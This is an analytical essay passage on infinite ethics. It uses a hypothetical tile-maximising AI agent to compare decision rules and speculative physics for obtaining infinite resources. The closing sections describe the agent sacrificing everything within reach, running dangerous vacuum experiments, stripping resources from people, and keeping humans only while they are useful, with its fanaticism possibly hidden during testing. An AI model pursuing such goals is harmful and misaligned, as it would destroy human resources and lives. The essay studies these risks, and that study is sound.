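The theory reached a wider audience in 2026 when Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, wrote that it resolves the deepest worry about infinite worlds because it makes finite consequences matter again. Schmied remained unsure about infinite rearrangements and the choice of a starting point in space, but argued that both follow from giving up cardinal numbers as the measure of size. Moving the starting point, for example, rearranges the whole of space. In an email that Schmied reproduced, Ord said that mathematical education has taught many of us principles about infinity that are useful elsewhere but wrong here. Schmied then used the same idea in *PSA there's a third option in the measure problem*, which contains the proposal, described earlier, to do without a measure.

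In a summary reprinted in the blog post *on infinite ethics*, Scott Alexander was surprised that infinities could behave so logically and asked why people hadn't started with this approach. He also mentioned a new problem, that the choice of ultrafilter is undetermined.

A reader of Schmied's essay gave a sharper objection, using two pairs of streams:

- 1, −1, 2, −2, … and −1, 1, −2, 2, …
- 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … and 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …

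The second pair is the first with a zero in front of each stream. Under any ultrafilter, both streams in one pair total 0, while in the other pair one stream is infinitely better, so adding the zero either creates or removes an infinite difference. The reader added that the better stream seems better only because its good things come earlier. Temporal discounting, which the theory was meant to avoid, would have given only a finite difference.

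This seems a strong objection to using one particular ultrafilter. It is weaker against Ord's preferred version, which doesn't rank either pair because the ultrafilters disagree. But an agent facing such a choice would need some other way to decide.

Another reader preferred to accept that many worlds can't be compared and use hyperreals only to evaluate the effects of actions. For a tile maximiser, this would combine Ord's numbers with Bostrom's causal approach. The agent would need infinite numbers only to account for the chance that it could add or destroy infinitely many tiles, and could use ordinary arithmetic for everything else.

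## Whether the agent would seek infinite resources

An agent that uses hyperreal totals would give up any finite number of tiles for a one-in-a-trillion chance of infinitely many. Some other repairs to the counting goal lead to the same choice, although the plain count does not. The agent's behaviour would depend on which rule it follows and on whether it is physically possible to obtain infinitely many tiles.

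### Infinite outcomes first, finite ones second

Bostrom's extended decision rule gives infinite outcomes priority without using a new kind of number. It builds on the philosopher George Schlesinger's suggestion about Pascal's wager that, if every option has an infinite expected value, one should choose the option most likely to secure the reward. Bostrom adds infinite harms to this comparison. An agent following his rule first compares the options' infinite outcomes, then uses finite values to break ties.

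1. For each option, find the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad. Subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep the options with the largest difference.
2. If more than one option is left, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

A plain tile count has no bad outcomes, so the agent first maximises the chance that infinitely many tiles exist and then uses the finite count to break ties. Suppose this chance is 70% whatever the agent does. Its options then tie on the first criterion, so it compares how many tiles each would add if the world were finite. It prefers adding 10^50 tiles to adding 10^30, so it launches its probes just as it would if it ignored infinity.

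Suppose the agent could spend all its resources on research that would make no tiles if the world is finite but would raise the chance of infinitely many tiles from 70% to 70.0000000001%. It would choose the research, even if the increase were a billion times smaller and the alternative were 10^100 tiles for certain.

The agent would keep this motive even if it were almost sure that infinitely many tiles already exist. If it were 99.99% sure, it would still see a 0.01% chance that the total is finite, and it would prioritise anything that might make the total infinite in that case. Complete certainty would remove the motive, but it would also leave no finite case for the tie-breaker to apply to, so all the options would tie.

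By contrast, an agent that maximises the plain expected count has no more reason to seek infinite resources than to make a single tile. If there are already infinitely many tiles, adding infinitely many more doesn't change the count, because ∞ + ∞ = ∞. Making an infinite total more probable doesn't change the expected count either, as shown earlier. The agent gains a reason to seek infinite resources only if its designers repair the goal so that the probability of an infinite outcome matters.

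The tie-breaker can also fail. Under a simplicity prior, the expected number of tiles is infinite even if we consider only finite worlds, so an agent with that prior could find that its options tie at both stages.

### Fanaticism and the hope that infinities cancel

Bostrom uses the term "fanaticism problem" for the priority given to tiny chances of infinite value. In his example, an act raises the chance of infinite good by far less than one in a trillion, but is certain to destroy a million human species. His rule makes this act right if it has no offsetting effect on the chance of infinite bad.

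Large finite prizes cause similar trouble, but we can often dismiss them because the chance of success is too small to justify what we would give up. We can't dismiss an infinite prize this way unless its probability is smaller than every positive number. Bostrom doubts that we could ever be that confident that we can't succeed.

Defenders of the rule may reply that improbable infinities cancel out. For every strange scenario in which pressing a button creates infinitely many tiles, we can imagine another in which pressing it prevents them. If the two are equally probable, the agent can ignore both and compare finite numbers.

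Bostrom answers that the cancellation would have to be exact. Our probabilities depend on rough judgements of simplicity, loose analogies and hunches, so it would be almost miraculous if they always balanced exactly. If they don't, the argument makes things worse, because a hunch would justify an enormous sacrifice.

His answer seems even stronger for an agent with a simplicity prior. To compare two buttons, the agent adds up, for each button, the weights of all the programs in which pressing it leads to infinitely many tiles. The shortest program for the left button may be about as long as the one for the right, but nothing makes the two sums exactly equal.

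In practice, the outcome might depend on how the software rounds numbers. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't represent a change much smaller than 10^−16 in a probability near 70%. The agent would miss smaller differences and use the finite tie-breaker instead. But rounding errors of about 10^−16 could also create a difference where none exists, and the agent would treat it as decisive. The order in which it added up its probabilities might then determine whether it built factories or laboratories.

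Bostrom also considers the hope that the infinities happen to favour sensible behaviour instead of cancelling out. Suppose the most likely route to infinite value is that our descendants discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. Ending hunger would then probably help and genocide would probably hurt, because a decent society that survives is more likely to make the discovery and use it well. He calls this an empirical stabilising assumption because it relies on facts about our world that could have been otherwise.

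For a tile maximiser, the corresponding assumption favours survival, knowledge and resources, but not decency towards people. Bostrom suggests that the rule might make research into infinite scenarios a top priority while we know so little about them. Other work could continue because indirect contributions count too. Bostrom mentions a richer and better educated society, whereas the agent would want power stations, computers and telescopes.

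Class action, under which the agent chooses for all its copies at once, is another way to reduce fanaticism. If infinitely many copies exist and all of them make tiles, ordinary tile-making already has an infinite effect, and this effect is far more probable than one that depends on a speculative discovery, so the speculative routes matter little. Bostrom points out that this works only if larger infinities don't outrank smaller ones, so an agent with hyperreal totals would also have to ignore the larger infinities.

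### Endless time on a finite store of energy

Freeman Dyson's 1979 hibernation scheme is the best-known proposal for doing infinitely many things with finite resources. He assumed that a mind could run at any temperature T, that its speed of thought was proportional to T, and that its power consumption was proportional to T². A mind at half the temperature thinks half as fast but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

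The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. The rate at which the mind can radiate heat falls as T³, which is faster than the rate at which it produces heat, so below a certain temperature it would have to spend most of its time asleep. Dyson let the fraction of time awake fall in proportion to T. If the temperature falls with time as t^(−p), then

- total thought grows as the sum of T × T, or t^(−2p), over all time, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2;
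- total energy grows as the sum of T × T², or t^(−3p), over all time, which is finite if p is more than 1/3.

With p at 0.4, for example, a finite store of energy pays for an infinite amount of thought.

An agent running a tile factory could make only finitely many tiles at once from a finite amount of clay. To make infinitely many over time, it would have to keep melting down old tiles to make new ones, wasting less and less energy on each one. This would help only if its goal counted every tile ever made, including those it had melted down.

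Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman objected in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that accelerating expansion sets a minimum temperature. The boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach us gives off faint radiation, at about 2 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero under the standard cosmological model. No machine can cool itself below its surroundings without using energy. At that temperature, erasing one bit of information takes a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of erasures. The mass of the Sun, converted entirely to energy, would allow about 10^100.

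In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) conclude from this objection that a civilisation with finite resources cannot keep computing with error correction for ever. Krauss and Starkman also argued that Dyson's scheme fails even if the universe's expansion is not accelerating, because any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of information. Dyson later accepted the objection for digital minds but not for analogue ones. An agent running on digital hardware could presumably rebuild itself as an analogue mind, but nobody has shown how such a mind would last for ever.

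### Whether the cosmic horizon is permanent

The minimum temperature and the limit on the agent's reach both depend on the expansion continuing to accelerate. Physicists call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy, and describe it with w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is a fixed property of empty space, w is exactly −1.

In a universe dominated by a substance with a constant w above −1, distances grow as t^(2/(3(1+w))). As space stretches, a light signal covers less and less distance, measured at the universe's present scale, so we find its total range by adding up 1/(size of the universe) over all future time. Sandberg and Manheim use the result that this sum is finite if w stays below −1/3, which means there is a horizon the signal can never cross. In a universe dominated by ordinary matter, where w is 0, distances grow only as t^(2/3), and a signal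 would eventually reach everything.

Sandberg and Manheim relied on a 2013 estimate of w, −0.98 ± 0.06, and wrote that there was no evidence for or against a changing w. In 2025 the DESI collaboration combined its galaxy distances with the cosmic microwave background and three collections of exploding stars. A changing w fitted the data better than a constant −1 by 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the collection. Later that year, a recalibration of one collection cut the highest figure to 3.2σ. Physicists usually require 5σ before they claim a discovery.

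In the preferred fits, dark energy is weakening. Suppose that w is −0.8 today and rises by 0.07 each time the universe grows by a tenth of its present size, values close to the 2025 results. If this continued, w would pass −1/3 in about nine billion years. The expansion would have stopped accelerating by then, and matter would later dominate again. There would then be no permanent horizon, and the agent could in principle reach unlimited matter.

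But this formula describes the past, and the data don't establish that it will hold in the future. Dark energy could settle at a new constant value, which would restore the horizon, or become negative, which could make the universe collapse. The standard model still predicts a permanent horizon, although the evidence for it is weaker than it seemed in 2021.

Even without a horizon, the agent could get infinitely many tiles only if its probes could keep travelling and matter lasted indefinitely. A coasting probe gradually slows down relative to the galaxies around it, so it would have to stop and refuel repeatedly. Sandberg and Manheim expect protons to decay eventually, as many theories predict, although no one has observed this decay. They consider endless settlement improbable because it would require several independent features of physics to be favourable.

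Even a small chance of this could change what an agent following Bostrom's rule does today. Energy spent on tiles now wouldn't be available to keep the agent going until the horizon disappears. The agent would therefore save as much energy as it could, and might put off making tiles for billions of years.

### Collapse, new universes and infinite computation

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed the opposite of Dyson's cold future. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he describes a closed universe that eventually collapses. If it collapses unevenly, the temperature differences supply unlimited energy, which intelligent life uses to think faster and faster. Life then has infinitely many thoughts before the final moment, which Tipler called the Omega Point. This would require light to cross the shrinking universe infinitely often and life to control the collapse everywhere.

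Current evidence is against this. The expansion is accelerating, and the curvature measurements described earlier lean slightly towards open space. Even a closed universe keeps growing if its dark energy stays constant. The maximum information a region can hold is proportional to its radius multiplied by its energy, so as the radius shrinks to zero, the energy would have to grow faster than the radius shrinks to make room for more thoughts. No solid tile would survive in such heat, so Tipler's scheme would help only an agent that also counted simulated tiles.

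An agent might instead try to create a new universe. In *Is It Possible to Create a Universe in the Laboratory by Quantum Tunneling?* (1990), Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven considered a small bubble of "false vacuum", a high-energy state of space like the one that may have driven inflation. A large bubble would inflate into a new universe, but producing one directly would require a singularity like the one at the big bang. A small bubble needs no singularity but would collapse, so they asked whether it could instead jump to the larger size by quantum tunnelling, a process that lets particles cross barriers they don't have the energy to get over.

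Their calculation led to a geometry that wasn't a proper spacetime, so they could only conjecture a formula for the probability. Ben Freivogel and colleagues later argued, in *Inflation in AdS/CFT* (2005), that no collision of particles can create an inflating region, even by tunnelling, because this would violate a basic rule of quantum mechanics. Their argument relies on a particular theory of quantum gravity, so it isn't conclusive. In typical models, an inflating region would need only grams or kilograms of mass, but at energies hundreds of billions of times those of the Large Hadron Collider.

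One advantage of this route for a tile maximiser is that the agent doesn't have to live for ever. If the new universe were infinite and had laws like ours, then by the argument given earlier, infinitely many tiles would appear in it. However, the agent could never check, because the new universe would look like a tiny black hole from outside and no signal would come back.

Tarsney and Wilkinson mention a related hypothesis by the physicist Lee Smolin, who suggested in 1992 that new universes form inside black holes in our universe. An agent that gave this idea some credence might throw its clay into black holes instead of making tiles.

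The agent might also try to complete infinitely many calculations in a finite time. A computer could do this if each step took half as long as the one before, but quantum mechanics limits a computer's speed according to its energy, so the energy would have to grow without limit. In 1993, John Earman and John Norton discussed a different method, in which a computer runs for ever outside a rotating black hole and an observer who falls in sees all of its work within a finite time. Some solutions of Einstein's equations allow this, but real black holes are unlikely to, because the incoming light would become infinitely energetic.

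The black hole is also of little use for making tiles. It would only let someone see all the results of the computer outside, which would still have to run for ever. If the agent could build a machine that lasted for ever, it could have the machine make tiles.

Sandberg and Manheim also consider faster-than-light travel. It would let the agent travel past the horizon, but it would also allow time travel, which they think would cause worse problems for a theory of value than a finite limit does.

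Tarsney and Wilkinson survey ways our future could contain infinite value, and think random fluctuations after the heat death come closest to established physics. But only some versions of the standard cosmological model imply these fluctuations. We can't predict how our actions would affect individual fluctuations, but Sandberg and Manheim note that an action that destroys space itself would be an exception. Our vacuum may be only temporarily stable, and an accident or experiment might trigger its collapse. An agent that counted only whole tiles would try to prevent this, because an empty but lasting universe could still produce infinitely many tiles by chance.

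### The case that attainable value is finite

Sandberg and Manheim argue that physics, if we understand it correctly, limits the value that any decision can create. Because nothing travels faster than light, the agent can reach only a finite amount of matter in a finite time, and that amount grows at most as the cube of the time. A factory therefore can't keep doubling its output. They estimate the mass in and around the Milky Way at 3 × 10^42 kilograms, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter, enough for about 2 × 10^41 one-kilogram tiles.

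Another argument is that a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information, and a decision-maker must represent the values involved. By one estimate, the reachable universe can hold at most about 8 × 10^121 bits. This argument is less convincing for a counting goal, because the number of tiles doesn't depend on whether anyone can write it down, and a program can represent an infinite total with a single symbol. The case for a finite total therefore rests mostly on the limits on matter and time.

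Someone might object that people regard some things as infinitely better than others. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can express such a ranking in a finite universe. If there can be at most M of each of three goods, they give the goods values of 1, M + 1 and M² + 1. These values don't quite work. When M is 10, they are 1, 11 and 101, so ten of the middle good (110 in total) outweigh one of the best. Values of 1, 11 and 121 would work, so their reply holds with a small correction.

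Such values reproduce the ranking of outcomes that are certain, but someone who would accept any chance of the best good, however small, needs larger ones. Sandberg and Manheim therefore argue for a minimum probability, below which an event is too unlikely to matter for decisions. An event falls below it if no evidence that could fit into the observable universe would convince an agent that the event had happened. They generously put this limit at about one in e^(10^123).

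This doesn't make a tile maximiser less fanatical, because the chance that our physics is wrong in a way that permits infinitely many tiles is surely far above that limit. Sandberg and Manheim admit that any chance that their argument is mistaken brings back infinite expected value.

Scientific progress has usually refined old theories rather than discarded them, and relativity and quantum mechanics both placed new limits on what is possible. These are good reasons to think that infinite resources are improbable, but under Bostrom's rule any positive probability is enough for the agent to seek them.

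They also question why a decision-maker should be neutral about risk in such a case. People often defend risk neutrality by saying that good and bad luck average out over many similar bets. But there is only one set of physical laws, so a bet on what they permit doesn't repeat. This is a fair reason for people to decline the bet, but it has no effect on a machine whose designers have told it to maximise an expected number.

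### What remains unsolved about infinite effects

Tarsney and Wilkinson's method, described earlier, lets an agent ignore the rest of the universe when it can predictably affect only finitely many places. They consider the problem unsolved for an agent that might predictably affect infinitely many.

They think that infinite improvements should take absolute priority over finite ones whenever we can compare them. Such improvements would almost certainly lie in the far future, because they need either endless time or very advanced technology. But some infinite effects may not be comparable. To adapt one of their examples, suppose an agent can slightly raise the chance that an endless row of shelves will hold 2, 6, 2, 6, … tiles instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, …. Infinitely many shelves would hold more tiles and infinitely many would hold fewer, so adding up the differences gives no answer unless we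 specify the order in which to add them.

Suppose one method of creating a universe has a 90% chance of producing one with infinitely many tiles, and another method has a 10% chance of producing a different universe with infinitely many. If the universes have no locations in common, the first method adds 0.9 expected tiles at each of infinitely many locations, and the second adds 0.1 at each of infinitely many others. The difference between the methods is an infinite sum with both positive and negative terms, so the principle that Tarsney and Wilkinson use for uncertain outcomes can't rank them. Bostrom's rule can rank them because it compares only the probabilities of success.

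Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge that the answer may depend on when a location in one outcome counts as the same location in another. If the two new universes were alternative versions of the same places, the 90% method would be better. Nobody has a settled account of when locations count as the same, and the designers of a tile maximiser would have to supply one.

They suggest that many ordinary decisions avoid these problems, since what someone eats for breakfast may make no difference to humanity's long-term survival. A tile maximiser would have fewer such decisions, because almost everything it does uses energy or matter that could have gone into research on new universes.

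### What each rule would lead the agent to do

The table compares the valuation rules for an agent that thinks the universe may already hold infinitely many tiles. In the middle column, the agent can add only finitely many. In the last column, it has a small but real chance of adding infinitely many, for example by creating a universe.

| Valuation rule | Only finite additions possible | Some chance of an infinite addition |
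|---|---|---|
| Cardinal total | Tie | Tie |
| Tiles the agent adds | Ordinary expansion | Tie among all options with any such chance |
| Tiles the agent adds, ignoring infinite cases | Ordinary expansion | Ordinary expansion |
| Extended decision rule | Ordinary expansion | Pursuit of infinity |
| Bounded utility | Ordinary expansion | Depends on the probability and on k |
| Density without class action | Tie | Usually a tie |
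| Density with class action | Ordinary expansion | Ordinary expansion |
| Distance weights | Expansion, with tiles packed near home | The same |
| Simplicity weights | Expansion towards places that are easy to describe | The same, if adding a tile raises the total |
| Hyperreal total | Ordinary expansion | Pursuit of infinity |

An agent that counts the tiles it adds may rank doing nothing equal to pursuing infinite resources, if doing nothing also has some tiny chance of leading to infinitely many extra tiles. Bostrom's rule would break the tie by comparing the probabilities, and the agent would then pursue infinite resources.

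A bounded goal can also lead to something like fanaticism if the designers choose a large k, the number of tiles at which utility reaches one half. If k is 10^60, for example, the agent would give up a guaranteed 10^45 extra tiles for a one-in-a-trillion chance of infinitely many.

The entries for distance and simplicity assume that the agent can apply its weights to new universes. A separate universe has no defined distance from the agent's starting point, so the designers would have to decide whether its tiles count. Density has a similar problem, because two unconnected spaces don't share a volume to average over.

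### Whether either tendency makes the agent safer

An agent whose options all tie is not necessarily harmless. As the earlier discussion of software showed, it could still carry out whichever plan came first on its list. The tie would also be unlikely to last, because designers who found that their agent did nothing useful would change it, and most of the repairs in the table bring back ordinary expansion. If the agent planned only a few years ahead during testing, its designers might never notice the problem.

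Seeking infinite resources doesn't give an agent a reason to leave people alone either. Research into exotic physics uses ordinary energy, matter and computers. The agent would want stars to power its accelerators and enough spare hardware to protect its work against accidents. As in the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, it would also have a reason to strip the resources from regions it doesn't care about.

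In some ways, such an agent would be worse than an ordinary tile maximiser. It would accept the certain loss of everything within reach, including all its existing tiles, for a tiny increase in the chance of making infinitely many tiles. It might also run dangerous experiments on the vacuum if it judged that the chance of creating a universe outweighed the risk of destroying this one.

The agent would keep trying to create a universe even after an attempt seemed to succeed, because it still couldn't be certain that the attempt had worked. The earlier agent that had to make only ten paperclips behaved in the same way.

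An agent seeking infinite resources might, however, be less willing to gamble with the resources it has than an ordinary tile maximiser. If output is proportional to resources, an ordinary tile maximiser is indifferent between half the affectable universe for certain and an even chance of all of it. But research into getting infinite resources may have diminishing returns. Suppose the agent would have a 1% chance of finding a way to get them with the whole affectable universe and a 0.9% chance with half of it. A coin toss for the whole would give it only a 0.5% chance, so it would rather take half for certain.

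An agent like this could prefer settling with a rival of similar strength to fighting it. But only rivals who can put its resources at risk would benefit. People who couldn't threaten the agent would have nothing to offer in return for being left alone, unless they could contribute to the research. Even then, it would have a reason to keep them only while they added more to its chances than the resources they used could.
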